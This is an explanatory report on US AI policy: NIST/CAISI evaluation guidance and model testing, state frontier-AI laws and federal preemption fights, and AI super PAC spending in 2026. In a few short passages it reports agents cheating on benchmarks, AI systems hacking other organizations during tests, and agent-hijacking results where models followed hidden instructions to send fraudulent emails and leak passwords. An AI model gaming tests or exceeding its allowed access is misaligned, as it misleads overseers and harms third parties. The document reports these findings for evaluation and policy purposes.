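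The fifth objective is to reduce the risk before release. If the remaining danger is too high, the developer should change or delay the release. It should also leave a margin of safety, because attackers will keep learning after the tests end. Training the model to refuse harmful requests has limited value here, since the gang can pose as a software company checking its own code. The developer could instead give the model to trusted defenders first, so they can find and fix flaws before criminals look for them. But hospitals and other organizations are often slow to install fixes, and some old systems can no longer receive them.

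The sixth objective is to watch for misuse after release and respond to it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model must rely on news reports, online forums and security bulletins. The institute also wants developers to pay outsiders who find weaknesses and to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith.

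The seventh objective is disclosure. The developer publishes regular reports on its tests and safeguards, leaving out details that would help attackers, and shares confirmed cases of misuse with other developers and incident databases.

For each practice, the institute lists records that would show whether a developer had followed it, such as the tasks in each test and the time and access a red team had. An outside auditor could check those records but could not fail the ransomware model on its score, because the guidance contains no passing score.

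### Guidance on benchmarks, agents and uplift

In 2026 NIST turned from the whole process of managing risk to the narrower problem of running a sound test.

| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests of language models | Initial draft of January 2026; comments closed March 31 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistical analysis of benchmark results | Published |
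| AI 800-4 | Monitoring models after release | Published |
| SP 2400-801 | How much a model improves a person's performance | Initial draft of November 2026; comments due February 22, 2027 |

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, which covers choosing a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks), running it and reporting the results. NIST acknowledged that consistent practices for making such tests valid and repeatable "are only beginning to emerge".

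A benchmark tests only a sample of the tasks a model might face, so its scores are uncertain. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, the ordinary margin of error puts its true score between about 50 and 70 percent, and a rival that scores 65 may be no better. NIST's *New Report* announced AI 800-3, which recommends statistical models that account for how hard each question is. NIST's researchers tried this approach on 22 frontier models and three popular benchmarks and found that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods.

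Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, are harder to test. The result depends on the software around the model as well as the model, and an agent with internet access may look up the answer instead of solving the problem. The center's researchers have written about agents that cheat on such tests. An international network of government AI institutes, NAAIMES (2026), already refers evaluators to the draft of AI 800-2 for advice on agents.

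Agents can also cause damage during testing. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their systems had hacked other organizations during tests. According to NIST, the center later published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents in training and evaluation. It has also started an initiative on standards for agents, which aims to ensure that they work securely for their users and can operate with one another.

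NIST announced its newest draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft deals with "uplift", the help a person gets from a model beyond what other resources provide. The 2025 misuse draft had already described how to study it. Researchers recruit people with the skills of a likely attacker, give the model to one group and ordinary tools to another, and compare how many finish a harmless version of the dangerous task. They keep the groups from sharing information and look closely at the best performers, because one very capable participant may matter more than the average.

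These studies are expensive. Suppose 20 percent of people can finish a laboratory task without the model. By the usual formula, researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 30 percent with it. A smaller study could easily miss a rise that large, and a developer might then conclude that its model gave no dangerous help.

### The testing agreements

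The center tests models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024. MeriTalk reported that the center later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on May 5, 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Meta was not among these five developers.

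The agreements let the center test models before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with weakened or no safeguards so that evaluators can see what a model is able to do. A model that refuses to help with an attack may still be capable of helping, and a criminal might find a way around the refusal. Experts from other agencies may take part in the testing, and they give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

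The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that were still unreleased. NIST has published few results for American models. It did not specify in its announcement how long the center gets with each model, or what a developer must do if the center finds something dangerous.

The center can show the developer a problem and inform other officials, and NIST calls the outcome "voluntary product improvements". The center cannot stop a release, and the National Security Agency's role under the June 2026 order does not change that.

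### Two published evaluations

In December 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published the results of a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model solved 45 percent of a set of public cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best of the other models they tested. The institute did not use the result to judge whether OpenAI should release o1.

In its best-known evaluation, reported in September 2025, CAISI compared three of DeepSeek's open-weight models with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some built by CAISI with universities and other agencies. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

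The differences in security were much larger. When evaluators used a common "jailbreak", a way of wording a request to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The center also tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while doing a task. Agents using the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those using American models to follow the hidden instructions, and in simulations they sent fraudulent emails and gave away passwords.

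These numbers could help a business choose a model for its agents. They are less useful for judging what a determined criminal could do, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can strip out its safeguards. The private benchmarks prevent developers from training on the questions, but outsiders can't repeat those tests.

The center has since evaluated two more Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It can download such models without an agreement, and its mandate includes comparing American systems with foreign ones. But the public gets more detail about Chinese models than about the unreleased American models that the testing agreements cover.

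The center also works with private firms on tests. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the center chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent. Models that identified a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

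Scale has a commercial interest in this work. Its head of policy and government relations, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company "could easily go build this over and over again" for other subjects. Meta, whose models such tests might cover, bought a 49 percent stake in Scale in 2025. Fenkell said the government should analyze the results and make the policy decisions itself.

### Lobbying over the guidance and the center

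Industry groups and safety advocates both tried to change AI 800-1, and both later saw their requests in it. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, asked the institute to acknowledge that misuse risk can only be measured poorly. SIIA says it also asked the institute to label practices "aspirational" if they lacked technical guidance. A footnote in the second draft similarly concedes that some objectives "may be difficult to fully achieve based on the state of the science".

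The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI development, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes that matched the safety group's earlier feedback, including more detail on timing. Both groups had reason to tell their supporters they had been effective, so these statements are weak evidence of who influenced the text.

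Large developers have generally supported the center itself. In October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter asking Congress to make the institute permanent. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, organized the letter. Opposition came mainly from Republicans who associated the institute with Biden's order, which their party's 2024 platform had promised to repeal. Congress ended its session without passing a bill to authorize the institute.

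The developers wanted a permanent center for practical reasons. Voluntary testing gives them access to government experts and classified knowledge about weapons, and it could persuade customers that a model is safe. It also gives them an alternative to offer when legislators propose mandatory rules. Safety groups wanted the center because it builds expertise that a future regulator would need. The two groups therefore agreed on having a center but not on what should happen after a model fails a test.

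Republican opposition has since eased. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law and authorize money for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Without such a law, a Commerce Secretary can rename or reorganize the center at will, and its funding depends on annual spending decisions.

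The center had an initial budget of $10 million in March 2024, according to EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. Meta spent more than two and a half times that amount on federal lobbying in 2025. NIST does not list a current budget or staff count on the center's page.

The center's leadership has also been unstable. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early 2025. In 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job after four days, according to Axios, and Chris Fall replaced him. Burns left while Anthropic was quarreling with the administration, but the timing alone does not show why he left.

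### Whether measurement is ready for standards

Critics of early standards argue that nobody can yet measure AI risk well enough to write them. The institute's 2025 draft supports much of this case. A model's score on one task may not predict its performance on a similar-looking task. Evaluators cannot safely imitate everything an attacker might do, and a simple test may suggest a danger that a more realistic one does not confirm. Tests can also understate risk, because after release thousands of users may find ways to improve a model that a small team missed.

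A rule with a fixed cutoff score would be vulnerable to all these errors. If Congress banned any model that solved 50 percent of a set of hacking puzzles, the ban might block a model that could not attack a real network, and developers could train their models to fail the puzzles. SIIA's objection is weaker against a requirement to run tests and publish the methods, because a developer can do that honestly while admitting that the results are uncertain.

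The reply to the critics is that measurement improves through use. Evaluators can compare their predictions with what people do with a model after release, then correct the tests. The institute recommended doing this and sharing methods so that others can find mistakes. AI 800-3 is an example of such progress because it grew out of the shortcomings of existing benchmark scores.

Taylor, who set up the center and now runs an AI company, goes further, arguing that AI capabilities are growing faster than the ability to check them and that closing the gap requires public, standardized tests. On this view, waiting for measurement to mature could mean it never catches up. His company works on AI that can check its own reasoning, so it might benefit from demand for verification, but the incidents in the summer of 2026 support his concern.

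The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, because the center also evaluates models. But the methods and results of most of its 40 or more evaluations are confidential, so outside researchers can't learn from them. Some secrecy is necessary, because a detailed report on how a model helped plan a biological attack could help an attacker. NIST could still publish more about how often its results matched the developers' own, which would show how far to trust company testing.

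## The campaign to override state AI laws

The only binding American laws written for frontier models are state laws. Since 2025, AI companies, their trade associations, the Trump administration and Republican leaders in Congress have tried to override state AI laws through two bills, an executive order, a court case and a proposal to Congress. By early December 2026, they had not overridden any state's law on frontier models.

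### The laws at stake

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. It succeeded SB 1047, the stricter bill he had vetoed a year earlier (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). An analysis for the California Legislature lists SB 53's sponsors as the advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. New York and Illinois then copied much of the text. The table compares the laws using GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

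| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties fall only on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline to report a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York |
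| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, except the framework and audit |

None of these laws requires a particular test or lets a state block a release. SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities and what it does about them, and must then follow it. If the developer promises in its framework to run a cyberattack test before each release and skips one, the state's attorney general can sue. The laws therefore make a company's voluntary commitments enforceable, but the company still writes them and can weaken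 them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The frameworks cover "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

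The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. If a model broke into another company's network during a test, the developer would probably not have to report it unless someone was hurt, the damage was catastrophic, or the model had deceived the developer to evade monitoring.

Only Illinois requires an audit. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. A developer could pass this audit by faithfully following a weak framework.

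New York's law was much tougher when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed to scale it back (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). She signed the original in December after lawmakers agreed to amend it the next year. The final text has no ban on risky releases, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that it cut the maximum fines by 90 percent. Industry lobbying has arguably changed state safety rules more through this kind of bargaining than through the federal campaign to override them.

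### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI models and automated decision systems for ten years. Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority. Senate rules require each part of such a bill to affect federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban to apply only to states that took money from a new $500 million fund for broadband and AI infrastructure.

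The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, NetChoice and several of the largest technology companies supported the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it, as did 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media warned that it would suspend state protections against harmful chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Anthropic was the main frontier developer to oppose it publicly.

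Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, decided the outcome. Her state had recently passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she had long worked on children's online safety. In late June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt state laws on both subjects, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics replied that companies could use this condition to challenge almost any child-safety law. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, which the Senate adopted by 99 votes to 1 on July 1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against the amendment.

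The margin exaggerates how unpopular the ban was, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove it once they knew they had lost. Republicans held 53 seats, so with Democrats united against the ban, four Republican defectors were enough to defeat it. The governors' letter probably helped by giving Republican senators a way to oppose the White House in the name of states' rights. Blackburn said Congress should not block state protections until it had passed its own, which suggests the child-safety groups' argument mattered too.

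### The 2025 defense bill

House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried again in November 2025 to override state AI laws, using the annual defense policy bill. President Trump called for one federal standard in place of fifty state ones. Andreessen Horowitz also wanted preemption, and an advocacy group tied to an AI super PAC announced a $10 million campaign for a national rule.

Much the same coalition opposed the plan as in the summer. Thirty-six attorneys general signed a letter against it, hundreds of state legislators signed another, and Republican governors Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Ron DeSantis of Florida criticized it. In early December, Scalise said Republican leaders would look for another bill to attach the measure to, and Congress passed the defense bill without it.

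Supporters of preemption had more trouble finding votes this time because the defense bill needed 60 in the Senate, including some Democrats. They had not agreed on a federal safety standard that might have won those Democrats over. The attorneys general and governors added pressure, but the bill would have been in trouble even without it.

### The order of December 11, 2025

Trump turned to executive action days later. His order, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and gives federal officials several tasks:

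- The Attorney General must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list must include any that make models alter truthful outputs or that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- States with laws on that list lose access to some federal broadband money, and agencies must consider similar conditions on other grants.
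- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.
- White House advisers must draft a law for Congress that preempts conflicting state rules.

The part about disclosure matters most for frontier safety because SB 53 and the laws that followed it work mainly by requiring companies to publish and report information.

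The order bars the advisers from proposing to preempt state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure, or government purchase and use of AI. These exceptions address some of the objections that defeated the moratorium, but they limit only the proposal to Congress. The order doesn't stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law, although the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that the White House has said it won't target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

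Cruz, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, stood beside Trump at the signing. Politicians from both parties objected, along with consumer and civil liberties groups. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has been one of the most persistent critics. He wrote that the President "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

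### What an executive order can do to a state law

Butler is right that the President cannot cancel a state law by order. California's attorney general can enforce SB 53 until a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. SB 53 gives way to federal law that preempts it, but the order itself does not preempt anything. The administration has to persuade a judge, find an agency with the necessary power, or withhold money.

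The task force can argue in court that a state law places an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023 with *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, which let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though farmers in other states would bear most of the cost. A state law that treats local and outside companies alike, as SB 53 does, is now difficult to attack on this ground alone.

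The First Amendment gives the administration a better argument against disclosure laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. SB 53 requires developers to disclose less controversial information, such as how they test their models, and allows redactions for trade secrets and national security. It should be easier to defend, but developers must also publish their opinions about risk, which a judge might treat differently from facts.

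Agencies can preempt state law only within the authority Congress gave them. The Federal Communications Commission regulates communications by wire and radio, and its power over AI models is doubtful. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court refused to let the FCC block all state net neutrality rules after the agency had said it lacked the power to write such rules itself.

The Federal Trade Commission went further, voting 2 to 0 on July 1, 2026 to seek comment on a draft policy statement, more than three months after the order's deadline. Broadband Breakfast reported that under the draft, federal regulation would implicitly override any conflicting part of a state law such as Colorado's AI Act. This "implied preemption" occurs when a company cannot obey both a state and a federal rule, or when the state rule obstructs Congress's purpose. But a policy statement only explains how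 an agency reads the law, and courts need not accept that reading. EPIC told the commission that it has no authority to preempt state law. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the proposal singles out a Colorado law the state had already repealed.

Federal funding may be the administration's most practical tool. The order targets broadband "non-deployment funds", the part of a federal program that states may spend on things other than building networks. Congress can attach conditions to grants, but an agency needs Congress's permission to add its own. The order applies its condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". In June 2026 the Associated Press found no indication that the administration had withheld any money.

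### The case against Colorado

The order criticized one state law by name, Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring and lending to guard against "algorithmic discrimination". The order claimed that the requirement could force models to give false answers. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law, and the Justice Department intervened on the company's side.

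On May 14, 2026, before any court had decided the case, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that mainly requires companies using AI to notify people. The change gave xAI and the administration much of what they wanted. EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

The lawsuit may have hurried the legislature, but it was not the only pressure. Polis had expressed misgivings when he signed the original law in 2024, businesses had lobbied for changes ever since, and lawmakers had already postponed it in 2025. The case is weak evidence of how a court would treat SB 53, because Colorado's law dealt with discrimination in everyday decisions rather than catastrophic risks from frontier models.

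The order does not seem to have deterred other states. An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans sponsored some of them. Illinois passed SB 315 almost unanimously. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, saying "we're pretty independent".

### The recommendation to Congress

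On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative framework that the order had called for. In it, the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that conflict with the administration's approach and to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems."

Congress has not enacted a federal override of state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed overriding certain state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Prominent members of both parties criticized the draft. By late November, Trahan wanted the bill to leave stronger state laws in place. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which makes a broad federal limit on state rules less likely.

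### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption argue first that differing state laws raise the cost of compliance. The December order says "50 different regulatory regimes" would be especially hard on startups. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, offers some support, describing New York's law as "another unique state standard". Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file statements about their ownership and to help pay for the state's oversight.

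For frontier models, though, the state laws differ little. According to Morrison Foerster, California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, and the Illinois requirements are nearly the same. One framework could satisfy all three states, and a developer that reported every incident within 72 hours would meet every ordinary deadline. Each state can also accept an incident report made under an equivalent federal rule, if one is adopted. Few startups will face the heavier duties, which begin at $500 million in revenue. A smaller company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must still report incidents and publish basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses.

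SB 53 has so far mostly required paperwork. A large developer must publish its framework, summarize its risk assessments with each new model, regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, and give employees who work on safety an anonymous way to raise concerns. The leading developers could adapt their existing frameworks, and Anthropic published a version for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. California's first public summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027, so nobody outside the state government can yet say how much work incident reporting has created.

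In the most revealing dispute so far, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. If the law has a hidden drawback, it may be the legal risk from vaguely worded commitments. Developers can reduce that risk by writing more precisely, though they might also reduce it by promising less.

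The complaint about a patchwork fits other kinds of AI law better, such as laws on chatbots. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon passed chatbot laws in 2026, many with rules for children, and companies may have to build different age checks or parental controls for different states. But the White House has promised to leave child safety, among other areas, to the states, so its plan would keep some of the most varied rules while removing more uniform ones.

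A second argument for overriding state AI laws is that they can be unfair to people in other states. Developers usually release the same model nationwide, so a California law can shape a product in Texas, where nobody voted for the law. California's SB 53 has no clause that limits it to models used in the state, whereas New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The objection would be strong against a state that banned a model or ordered changes to it, because the developer might withdraw or alter the model everywhere. It is weaker against a requirement to publish a document, because Texans would still have the same model and would have more information about it.

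Preemption's supporters also point out that the federal government knows more about national security. Judging whether a model could help build a biological weapon may require classified information, which NIST's testing center can access and a state emergency office cannot. This is a good reason not to have states license models, but under the existing laws state officials judge whether a company followed its framework and told the truth, not whether its model is safe. State officials can pass incident reports to federal agencies, and companies can redact anything that would endanger national security. State officials may still struggle to recognize an inadequate framework, which is one reason the Illinois audit could be useful.

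### The case for keeping state rules until Congress acts

Opponents of preemption reply that removing state laws now would leave nothing binding in their place. Newsom defended SB 53 as necessary "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker blamed that absence on politicians "captive to special interests" when he signed SB 315 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The premise that Congress is slow is hard to dispute. The 2025 moratorium would have lasted until 2035 without requiring Congress to write a replacement.

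It is less clear how much the public would lose. SB 53's maximum fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company that just meets its $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. But without it, companies could quietly drop their safety frameworks, and employees who work on catastrophic risks would lose a specific legal protection against retaliation. Voluntary federal agreements do not replace these modest safeguards.

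States can also try ideas before the whole country adopts them. Illinois will show whether enough qualified auditors exist and whether their reports are useful to the public. However, states may copy a rule before anyone has tested it, which weakens this argument. New York and Illinois both adopted California's 10^26 threshold, and Illinois passed its law only a few months after SB 53 took effect. If the threshold proves to be a poor indicator of danger, all three states will have to correct it.

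State laws may also make Congress more likely to act. A company subject to three state laws has more reason to accept a federal one than a company subject to none, and a moratorium would remove that pressure. Since 2025, House negotiators have moved from a long freeze toward a bill with federal duties while states kept legislating, which is consistent with this view. But alarming AI incidents and the 2026 election results also encouraged this shift, so it is uncertain how much the state laws contributed.

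Most state officials who oppose preemption don't oppose a federal law. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to immediately create a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). In the meantime, states can use older, general consumer protection laws. On October 14 eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under such laws in their own state courts, alleging that it had deceptively marketed ChatGPT as safe (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). Many preemption proposals would leave these laws in place, so developers could still have to defend their safety claims in many different state courts even if Congress set a ceiling on AI-specific rules.

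## AI super PACs in the 2026 elections

AI investors and executives also tried to influence who would be elected to Congress and write federal AI rules. They worked mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates or coordinate spending with them. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, which politically active nonprofits often don't have to do.

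In September 2026, the Campaign Legal Center counted $180 million in contributions from AI developers and their leaders to both kinds of group. AI super PACs spent about $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Part of the difference is $40 million that Anthropic gave only for public education and policy work. The largest network also finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

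That network reported no new donations from July to September, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). *Tech Influence Watch* (White) gives a much larger total of $526.6 million, which combines contributions from AI and cryptocurrency companies and their associates.

### The two networks

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the investor Ron Conway and others. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million (see Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)).

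That total may include money that was never given. Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). In the fall, Brockman told OpenAI staff he had no plans to give the second half, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

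The Leading the Future network wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. Its cofounder Josh Vlasto says it supports a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". It works through a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican one, American Mission. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules.

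Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead the rival group, Public First Action. It is a nonprofit with its own super PACs for each party. It wants AI companies to disclose more, supports export controls on AI chips, and opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal standard (Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026)). By the end of June it had raised over $80 million. Of that, $20 million came in ten days, which its organizers attributed to a backlash against pro-industry spending (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)).

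Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. In its July statement, Anthropic (2026) said that neither donation could be used to influence any candidate's election. The restriction has limited effect, because Anthropic's money can pay for the group's policy work and free other donors' money for campaigns. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself.

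By late June, the safety camp's super PACs had spent nearly $28 million in these races, compared with $22 million for Leading the Future and its allies, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

### What the advertisements said

Many of the industry's advertisements barely mentioned AI. Before a Republican primary in Texas in March, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the advertisement's closest reference to AI was his support for technology investment to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination.

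In the Illinois primaries that month, AI and cryptocurrency groups promised Democratic voters that their candidates would fight President Trump. Fortune (2026) found that their material "only occasionally alluded to their industries". Leading the Future could therefore present itself as pro-Trump in Texas while its Democratic arm courted Trump's opponents elsewhere. A candidate who wins with such advertising owes the network a favor, but the victory is almost no evidence of what voters think of AI rules.

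### Alex Bores in New York

The most expensive contest was the June 23 Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, a Manhattan seat that Representative Jerry Nadler was leaving. Leading the Future targeted Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Spending for and against Bores totaled $21.3 million, more than two-fifths of what the two networks spent on all primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

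Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Estimates of the spending in support of him range from about $15 million for Public First alone to $19 million for all the groups that backed him. The higher figures probably include a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, which City & State (2026) counted alongside the groups with ties to Anthropic.

Think Big's advertising claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" Bores. His supporters used the attacks in their own advertising. In one advertisement, a robotic voice played the part of an AI super PAC funded by Trump's biggest donors and "designed to destroy Alex Bores", according to Fortune (2026).

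Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won 39 percent of the vote. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counted the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive race, but there are good reasons to doubt that the network caused it. Nadler had chosen Lasher as his successor, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Observers had expected Lasher to win.

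The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). In March, a poll for Public First Action put Bores at 20 percent and Lasher at 19. By then Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million on attacks, while one safety group had spent about $600,000 supporting him, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. His early rise came before most of the spending in his favor. But both Calvin and the poll's sponsor wanted Bores to win, and candidates often gain support anyway as voters get to know them.

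Leading the Future got little policy benefit from Lasher's victory. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a halt to data center construction. In his victory speech, he said he would not take his "cues" from either AI company, and he pledged to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores.

### The November elections

The industry became more cautious after the primaries. Just before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

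The network's largest spending in a competitive race was in the South Carolina Senate contest, where super PACs linked to it supported Republican Darline Graham. Stan puts their spending at $4.8 million. Democrat Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline," won the race.

The table shows the two networks' spending in some of the closer races, using figures from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Her figure for South Carolina is lower than Stan's.

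| Race | AI spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's side: $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary | Don Davis (D) |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
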